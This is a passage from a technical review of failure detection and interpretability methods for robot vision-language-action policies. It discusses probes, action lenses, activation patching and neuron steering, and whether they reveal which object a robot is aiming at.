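The other plan-based scores have the same weakness. Resampled plans for the wrong burner would agree with each other, as would successive plans, and the commands would be of ordinary size. Agia and colleagues measured the effect in tasks where the policy tended to stall, drift away or steadily carry out the wrong plan. STAC detected only 44% of these failures. They then added a vision-language model that took a video of the run and a description of the task as input. Together, the two alarms detected 93% of the failures, and the false-alarm rate rose by 7 percentage points. The second alarm could compare the robot's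 behavior with its assigned task, which no measure of plan consistency can do.

SAFE has a much higher detection rate for π0.5 in RoboCasa (0.83 against 0.49), which may be because some of these confident mistakes can be detected from the activations. The comparison doesn't establish this, because it doesn't break down the detected failures by type.

accel also missed failures of precision, such as pressing a small microwave button slightly off-centre or failing to seat the lid of a blender. An error of a few millimetres is enough to fail these tasks, but it changes the denoising path no more than ordinary variation between plans does. A more sensitive threshold would catch some of these errors at the cost of many more false alarms.

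Combining scores can catch some failures that a single score misses. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) tested two signals that take little compute, one of which is more accurate while the other detects failures earlier. Only the combination was reliable across tasks. The earlier signal was better at detecting policies that repeated an action endlessly or fell back on standard movements that did not fit the scene.

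### Why a failure forecast does not identify an aim

People decide what counts as failure. The robot at the wrong burner failed because it had been told to turn on a different one, and the same movements would have been a success if the instruction had named the burner it turned on. A forecast of failure therefore predicts whether the robot's behaviour will match someone else's goal. Neither a low score nor a high one identifies which burner the policy was targeting.

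The changed-instruction test by Jiang and colleagues shows how large this gap could be. Each time π0.5 went for the original object, the run was a failure under the new instruction. If the plans were the same as in the original, successful runs, an alarm that read only plans would go off at its false-alarm rate, catching only about one in ten of these failures.

Some false alarms may be better evidence of an aim than smooth successes are. Rao and colleagues found that many of accel's false alarms came from runs in which the robot fumbled, for instance by dropping an object, and then recovered. These alarms count as false because the robot eventually succeeded. But a robot that picks up a fallen object and carries on has kept pursuing an outcome after the scene changed, which is what a test of intent is meant to detect. A retry alone could be habit, as with the policies that repeat one action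 endlessly, so it is stronger evidence if the gripper goes to where the object fell.

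## What probes of activations show about the robot's target

A failure alarm reduces a plan to a score, and the score can be the same whichever burner the robot is heading for. A probe can be more specific, because researchers can train it to pick out an object by name. Its input is the network's activations, the numbers that each layer computes on the way to the output. In a vision-language-action model, the backbone, which is pretrained on images and text, computes a list of activations for each word of the instruction and each patch of the camera images. The action expert, which turns noise into motor commands, computes a list for each future command at every denoising step.

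### Training and checking a probe

Jiang and colleagues, who ran the changed-instruction test described at the start, trained probes to recover the object that the instruction named. They used ten simulated scenes with six objects each and changed only one word or phrase in instructions such as "pick up the ketchup and place it in the basket". For each of the 60 combinations, they averaged the backbone's activations over the words of the instruction. They then fitted a linear formula:

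$$\min_{W,b}\;\|XW + \mathbf{1}b^{\top} - Y\|^2 + \lambda\|W\|^2$$

Each row of $X$ holds the averaged activations for one combination. The same row of $Y$ has a 1 in the column of the named object and 0 in the others. The weights $W$ and the offsets $b$ are the probe, and fitting them doesn't change the policy. $\lambda$ sets the penalty on large weights. Given a new row, the probe scores every object and picks the one with the highest score.

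A probe can fit its training examples well even if the activations contain no information about the target. A row from π0.5 has about 2,000 numbers, so a linear formula can usually match any labels, even random ones, on 60 such rows. Researchers therefore test a probe on examples left out of training. They can also shuffle the labels and train again, which should reduce accuracy on the left-out examples to chance, or 10% for the ten equally common objects here.

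A probe can pass both checks by detecting something that is only correlated with the label. If the instruction named the red cup only in scenes with a blue tablecloth, a probe could learn to detect the tablecloth instead of the target. Jiang and colleagues reduced this risk by pairing every scene with six objects and every object with six scenes.

Liao and Cao (2026), in *Present but Not Remembered*, found a clear case of the problem in Octo-Small, a diffusion policy that receives the previous camera image as well as the current one. Their probe recovered the previous scene from the activations with an R² of up to 0.40, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. The R² fell to about zero with shuffled labels, which suggested that the probe was sound. But when they removed everything that the current image could predict, the best of 81 probe settings reached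 only 0.02, because the probe had been relying on information about the previous scene that was also in the current image.

To test whether the policy used this information, they also swapped in the previous-image activations from a different recording. Octo's sampling is random, so even swapping in a recording's own activations shifted the action a little, and they subtracted that amount. The swap had a significantly larger effect than it did with an intact current image only when the current image was completely black. That extra effect was gone by layer 6, although a probe could still read the previous scene through the last layer.

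A probe can find any direction in which the examples differ, whether or not the rest of the network uses it. In the linear case, suppose a probe computes $w\cdot h$ from activations $h$, and the next layer computes $u\cdot h$. If $u\cdot w = 0$, moving $h$ in the direction $w$ changes the probe's output but not the next layer's.

### The requested object is still readable

In the simulated test, all four policies mostly went for the original object instead of the newly requested one. On physical robots, π0.5 went for the original object in 80.8% of trials and the requested one in 10.8%. For GR00T N1.7 the figures were 94.2% and 4.2%.

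Yet the probes identified the requested object almost perfectly in both models, before and after fine-tuning on the robot tasks. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the failure can't be due to the network losing the object's name. This conclusion is correct but modest, because the probe reads the activations of the instruction's own words. The words "milk" and "ketchup" enter the network as different numbers, and a probe needs only some trace of that difference to tell them apart. High accuracy therefore doesn't show that the network had connected the word to a particular carton on the table, let alone selected that carton.

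The instruction does affect what these policies do. When Jiang and colleagues replaced its nouns at random, or the whole sentence with an unrelated one, π0.5 completed the original task less often:

| Instruction | LIBERO-Object | LIBERO-Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.2% | 98.0% |
| Random nouns | 96.6% | 81.5% |
| Unrelated sentence | 64.9% | 11.7% |

The difference between the two groups of tasks probably reflects how clearly the scene indicates the task. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, found a similar pattern when they gave π0.5 an empty instruction. It succeeded in 31.6% of runs on LIBERO-Object, where the scene usually makes the task clear, but in only 5.8% on LIBERO-Goal, where it often doesn't. When they told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 runs. A probe could classify the kind of instruction with over 99% accuracy in every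 model they tested that takes instructions.

To investigate why a readable word has so little effect, Jiang and colleagues first looked at attention, which lets one position in the network take in information from others. Instruction words supplied 26% to 28% of the total contribution to the action expert through attention for π0.5 on LIBERO, about 2% on a set of two-armed tasks and 10% on the physical robot. In one example, the instruction changed from tomato sauce to BBQ sauce, but attention from the words for the target stayed on the tomato sauce, which the robot picked up. They present both results as descriptive rather than causal.

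These shares also leave out an indirect route, in which the words change the activations of the image patches and the action expert then reads those patches. *VLA-Trace* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested both routes in π0.5 by blocking attention. Stopping the action expert from reading the words directly left success between 96.5% and 99.0% on three groups of LIBERO tasks, but cut it from 93.5% to 39.0% on the group with the longest tasks. Stopping it from reading the images left success at 4% or less on all four groups. Leaving the action expert alone but stopping words and images from mixing in the backbone cut success on LIBERO-Goal from 96.0% to 11.5%. Much of the instruction's influence on π0.5 therefore seems to travel through the image positions, so a small direct share doesn't mean that the instruction matters little.

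Jiang and colleagues' other clue comes from fine-tuning. They broke π0.5's instruction activations into 12 components and measured how much of each component's variation depended on the scene and how much on the named object. In every layer they analysed from the second onwards, fine-tuning increased the scene's share and reduced the object's share in all 12 components, though the object's name was still there. A probe wouldn't detect this change, because it can amplify a small difference as easily as a large one.

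### An action prediction at every layer

A probe of the instruction's words does not show how the robot plans to move. To test whether the changed instruction affected the plan, Jiang and colleagues built a tool called an action lens. Normally, the policy computes a velocity only from the output of the action expert's last layer. The lens applies the same operations to the activations after every layer, at every denoising step. It needs no training and gives 180 readings for one π0.5 plan, one for each of 18 layers at each of ten steps.

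For layer $l$ at denoising time $s$, the lens takes the velocity $\hat v$ read from that layer and moves the sample forward by one ordinary step:

$$\hat a^{(s,l)} = x_s + \delta\,\hat v^{(s,l)}$$

The researchers recorded one successful run per model. At each point where the policy generated a new plan, they generated the plan again from the same starting noise with a different instruction, without executing it, and measured the average squared difference from the original prediction. The difference was generally smallest when the new instruction named an object absent from the scene, larger when it named another visible object, and largest when it was an unrelated sentence. The differences generally grew towards the later denoising steps, with some variation between layers and models.

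The lens would show this growth even if the instruction had the same effect throughout denoising, so the growth alone doesn't show that the target becomes settled late. Suppose the new instruction adds a constant amount $c$ to π0.5's velocity at all ten steps. The two predictions then differ by $0.1c$ after the first step, $0.2c$ after the second, and $c$ after the tenth. The squared difference grows a hundredfold because the two samples keep drifting apart. The clean-action estimate, which follows the velocity for all the remaining time, would differ by $c$ from the first step. Early lens readings are also mostly noise, and the noise is identical in both cases.

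The lens also doesn't show which way the plan changed, because a squared difference is the same whether the plan moved towards the requested object, away from it or upwards. The unrelated sentences caused the largest differences even though they specified no valid target. The policies still mostly went for the original object, so a change in the plan seldom redirected the arm.

The result shows that the instruction affects the unfinished plan, but not whether, or when, an observer could tell from that plan which object the robot will approach. An experimenter could find out by taking runs where the robot goes to each object and measuring how far each clean-action estimate has moved from the path to one object towards the path to the other.

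### Swapping activations between runs

Probes and the lens read a network's activations without changing what the network does. In activation patching, the experimenter intervenes by copying activations from one run into another and checks whether the output changes accordingly.

*Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) uses this method to separate an object's identity from its location. The instruction asks for a banana in one run and an apple in another, and the two fruits swap positions between runs. Suppose the banana is on the left in the first run and on the right in the second. If activations copied from the banana run into the apple run encode the object's identity, the arm should turn right, toward the banana. If they encode its location, the arm should keep going left, where the banana was in the first run.

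The researchers made over 775,000 such swaps in π0.5 and two other models, MolmoAct2 and MolmoBot, always with the same starting noise. In the early and middle layers, the activations of the noun determined which object the arm reached for. In the middle and later layers, the activations of other words encoded where to reach. π0.5 also stored this location at the image positions, which fits the indirect route above.

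To measure an effect, they compared two changes to the arm's path. Let $p$ be the change that the patch causes, and $r$ the change that occurs when the instruction names the other object instead. The effect is the share of $r$ that the patch reproduces:

$$E = \frac{p \cdot r}{r \cdot r}$$

$E$ is 0 if the patch moved the path no closer to the path for the other object, and 1 if the patch moved it all the way there. Unlike the lens's squared difference, $E$ depends on the direction in which the path moved. The action expert in MolmoBot has 36 connections to the backbone, and patching only the one at layer 24 gave an $E$ of over 0.5. In π0.5, patching the best three neighbouring connections gave an $E$ of over 0.7.

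These measurements cover only the first plan of each run, but the researchers also tested whole runs. A MolmoBot trained with only connections 23 to 25 succeeded in 46.7% of 3,000 episodes, compared with 46.9% for the full model. On a physical robot, π0.5 succeeded in 67 of 100 trials when its action expert could read only three backbone layers, and in 64 when it could read all 18. The information needed for the movement therefore passes through a narrow part of the network, which would be a sensible place for a probe.

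A noun can redirect the arm in these models, but it mostly failed to in Jiang and colleagues' test. Training data could explain the difference. Jiang and colleagues used policies fine-tuned on LIBERO, where a scene often comes with a single task, so a policy can learn the task from the scene and training does little to make it use the noun. This is an inference, since neither group ran its test on the other's models.

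### Replaying another task

Grant and colleagues recorded the activations of a policy's action expert during one task, then substituted them throughout a run with a different scene and instruction. Over 1,968 episodes, π0.5's actions were closer to the recorded task than to the current one 99.6% of the time. Random changes of the same size had no more effect than chance. The figure was much lower for SmolVLA (52.1%) and GR00T N1.5 (57.0%), and for GR00T it fell to 6.7% when they compared the gripper's velocity instead of the commanded actions.

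They repeated the test on a physical arm with two tasks, stacking blocks and putting a soft toy in a bowl. When they swapped in activations recorded during block stacking, the arm went for the blocks in 26 of 26 trials, despite an instruction to move the toy. The reverse swap worked in 18 of 26. The arm did the wrong task in none of 49 trials without a swap and in one of 48 with a random change.

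Grant and colleagues then moved the object 10 to 15 cm from where it had been during the recording. In all 50 trials with recorded activations, the arm went to the old position, where it grasped a different block if one was there and otherwise closed its gripper on nothing. They conclude that the policy stores a movement tied to fixed coordinates rather than a task such as "pick up the toy".

The test doesn't fully support that conclusion. In π0.5, the researchers overwrote the activations in the last two of the action expert's 18 layers with recorded ones, and on the physical arm they also reused the recorded starting noise. By those layers, the network has already computed where to move, and little computation remains for the current scene to affect. Replaying the activations is therefore close to replaying the movement. Without the swap, the same arm went to the object's new location,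 so the coordinates in the last layers normally come from the camera images.

This matters for deciding whether a policy that persists with an object is aiming at it or repeating a memorised reach. A policy that is aiming at an object should follow it when it is moved, and π0.5 did so on this robot. But Grant and colleagues also describe a simulated policy that put a can of soup on the floor after they moved the basket by 5 cm. A policy may respond to small changes in some objects but not in others, so each case needs its own test.

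Their evidence about where the goal is stored is stronger. They gave the models no instruction and edited the backbone's activations at the positions where the instruction would have been. This restored the right goal in four of five models, while random edits and edits taken from the wrong task didn't. To predict which object the robot will go for, it therefore looks better to probe the backbone than the end of the action expert, which mostly encodes the movement.

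### Which words matter, and where

Wulff and Cangelosi patched the action experts of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 one layer at a time, using 10,000 moments from recorded LIBERO demonstrations. They corrupted the instruction in one of five ways and estimated how much restoring a layer's original activations would change the training error. Swapping words such as "left" and "right" had the largest effects in the early layers. Naming an object that wasn't in the scene had little effect, and in GR00T N1.7 it had about the same effect as replacing the noun with a synonym.

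Wulff and Cangelosi made most of these estimates with attribution patching, a shortcut that uses gradients instead of an actual swap. When they checked the shortcut against real swaps, the correlation was 0.95 for GR00T N1.7 but only 0.09 for π0.5. For the left-right changes in π0.5, the shortcut also got the sign wrong. Its results for that model are therefore unreliable.

In GR00T N1.7, changing a direction word had a large effect on the output but barely altered the overall pattern of activations. This is the reverse of the probe problem, where a difference that was easy to read from the activations had little effect on the output.

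The study measured error against the original demonstration and ran no robot, so it doesn't show whether the models responded correctly to the changed words. If the instruction changes from "left" to "right", the error goes up when the model correctly plans a movement to the right, but it also goes up when the new word merely disrupts the plan.

### Steering with single neurons

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, set neurons' activations directly rather than copying them from another run. Each neuron they considered adds a fixed list of numbers to the layer's output, scaled by how active the neuron is. The researchers compared these lists with the network's vocabulary, picked neurons whose closest words related to ideas such as "slow" or "up", and held 10 or 20 of them at a fixed level.

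In simulation, steering the "fast" neurons of the OpenVLA model produced movements 27.7% larger on average than steering the "slow" ones. The researchers also tested π0-FAST, a relative of π0, on a physical arm. Steering the "low" neurons gave the lowest paths and the "slow" neurons the smallest predicted steps, but the "high" and "fast" neurons made little difference. In the speed test, the robot executed only the unsteered commands while the researchers recorded what the steered model would have done. Adding words like "low" or "slow" to the instruction had a weaker effect than steering the neurons.

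These results are causal, but they concern how the arm moves rather than what it moves towards. Both models generate commands as a sequence of symbols instead of denoising a plan, so the experiment has no unfinished plan to compare with. Grant and colleagues cite later work that comes closer to identifying a target, in which changing internal features of π0.5 altered which object it chose under an empty instruction.

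### How far along the task is

A probe can also recover information that no single action chunk contains. A one-second plan to lift the gripper looks much the same after the first grasp of a long task as after the last. In *Progress Probes P²*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe on π0.5's backbone to estimate how much of the task remains.

The labels require no human judgement, because in a successful run of $T$ steps the fraction remaining at step $t$ is $1 - t/T$. With 300 successful simulated runs of six tasks, the probe reached an R² of 0.83. The same kind of probe on the image-and-text model before any robot training reached 0.69. Learning to produce actions seems to make progress easier to read from the activations, though much of it is visible in the images anyway.

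To turn this into a failure alarm, Bhardwaj and colleagues subtract the fraction that should remain at that point in an average successful run:

$$\text{score}_t = \hat\zeta_t - \left(1 - \frac{t}{\mu_T}\right)$$

Here $\hat\zeta_t$ is the probe's estimate and $\mu_T$ is the average length of successful runs. If those runs take 100 steps, 40% of the task should remain at step 60. If the probe estimates that 70% remains, the score is 0.3, and the robot is well behind.

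Over 600 simulated runs, this score ranked a failed run above a successful one 91% of the time. On the same runs, the figure was 79% for plan entropy, 48% for STAC, which compares successive plans, and 93% for SAFE, the probe trained on both successes and failures. On a physical arm, the progress probe scored between 66% and 92% at telling failed moments from successful ones on five tasks, but only 26% on pouring coffee beans, below the 50% expected from guessing. Spilled beans take up little of the image, and Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that the activations may hardly change when beans spill.

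Like some of the earlier alarms, this score partly tracks elapsed time, since it would rise steadily with $t$ even if the probe's estimate never changed. Bhardwaj and colleagues didn't compare it with elapsed time alone. The score also gave little early warning. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, it had detected none of the failures by a quarter of the way through an episode, 19% by halfway and 54% by three quarters.

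A probe that measures progress through a task doesn't identify the robot's target. It learned what the stages of a task look like but wasn't trained to check which object the instruction named, so a robot that smoothly puts the wrong bottle in the basket may appear to be on schedule.

### Plans and probes on the same questions

Bhardwaj and colleagues compared plans and probes on the same runs, but only for detecting failure. None of the studies discussed here did this for identifying a target, so the comparison below, except for the failure results, is an inference from separate experiments.

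| | Plans | Probes |
|---|---|---|
| What they can identify | The gripper's path, and an object if the path reaches one | Any fact with labelled examples, such as the named object or the progress made |
| Labels needed | None to read a path | Examples for each fact, though progress labels are automatic |
| Access needed | Outputs for finished plans, the denoising steps for unfinished ones | Internal activations |
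| Earliest reading | The first denoising step, when the estimate may still average several modes | Before denoising, if the probe reads the backbone |
| Typical mistake | Treating an average or a push from the noise as a choice | Reading a fact that the policy doesn't use |

A backbone probe gives an early reading, but the backbone processes the images and the instruction without receiving the starting noise. If the noise determines whether the arm takes the left or the right cup, as in Ma and colleagues' two-cup task, the probe can at best estimate the probability of each choice. The clean-action estimate and the action expert's activations do depend on the noise, so either could reveal the choice as denoising proceeds.

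Jiang and colleagues' results can be used to estimate roughly how well each probe would predict the object that the robot approached. A perfect probe for the requested object would have been right in 13.0% of π0.5's simulated trials and 1.3% of GR00T N1.7's. Their other probe identified the scene, and looking up the original object for that scene would have given the right answer in 86.5% and 96.5% of trials, respectively. The scene probe is the better predictor because the robot's behaviour depended on the scene.

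The robot reached the object by executing its plans, so the last plans must have led to that object. How much earlier the plans did so is unknown. The robot may produce several plans before the gripper's path shows which of two neighbouring bottles it will approach, and until then someone watching the plans has less evidence of the target than someone who knows the scene.

A fairer comparison would use a probe trained to predict the object the robot went on to approach, rather than the object named in the instruction. π0.5 would suit this test because it sometimes followed the new instruction but usually didn't, so the two labels would match in some runs and differ in others. The experimenter could then compare the probe with the clean-action estimate at each denoising step of the same runs. If the probe predicted the object better, patching the activations it uses would show whether they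 determine the robot's choice or only correlate with it.
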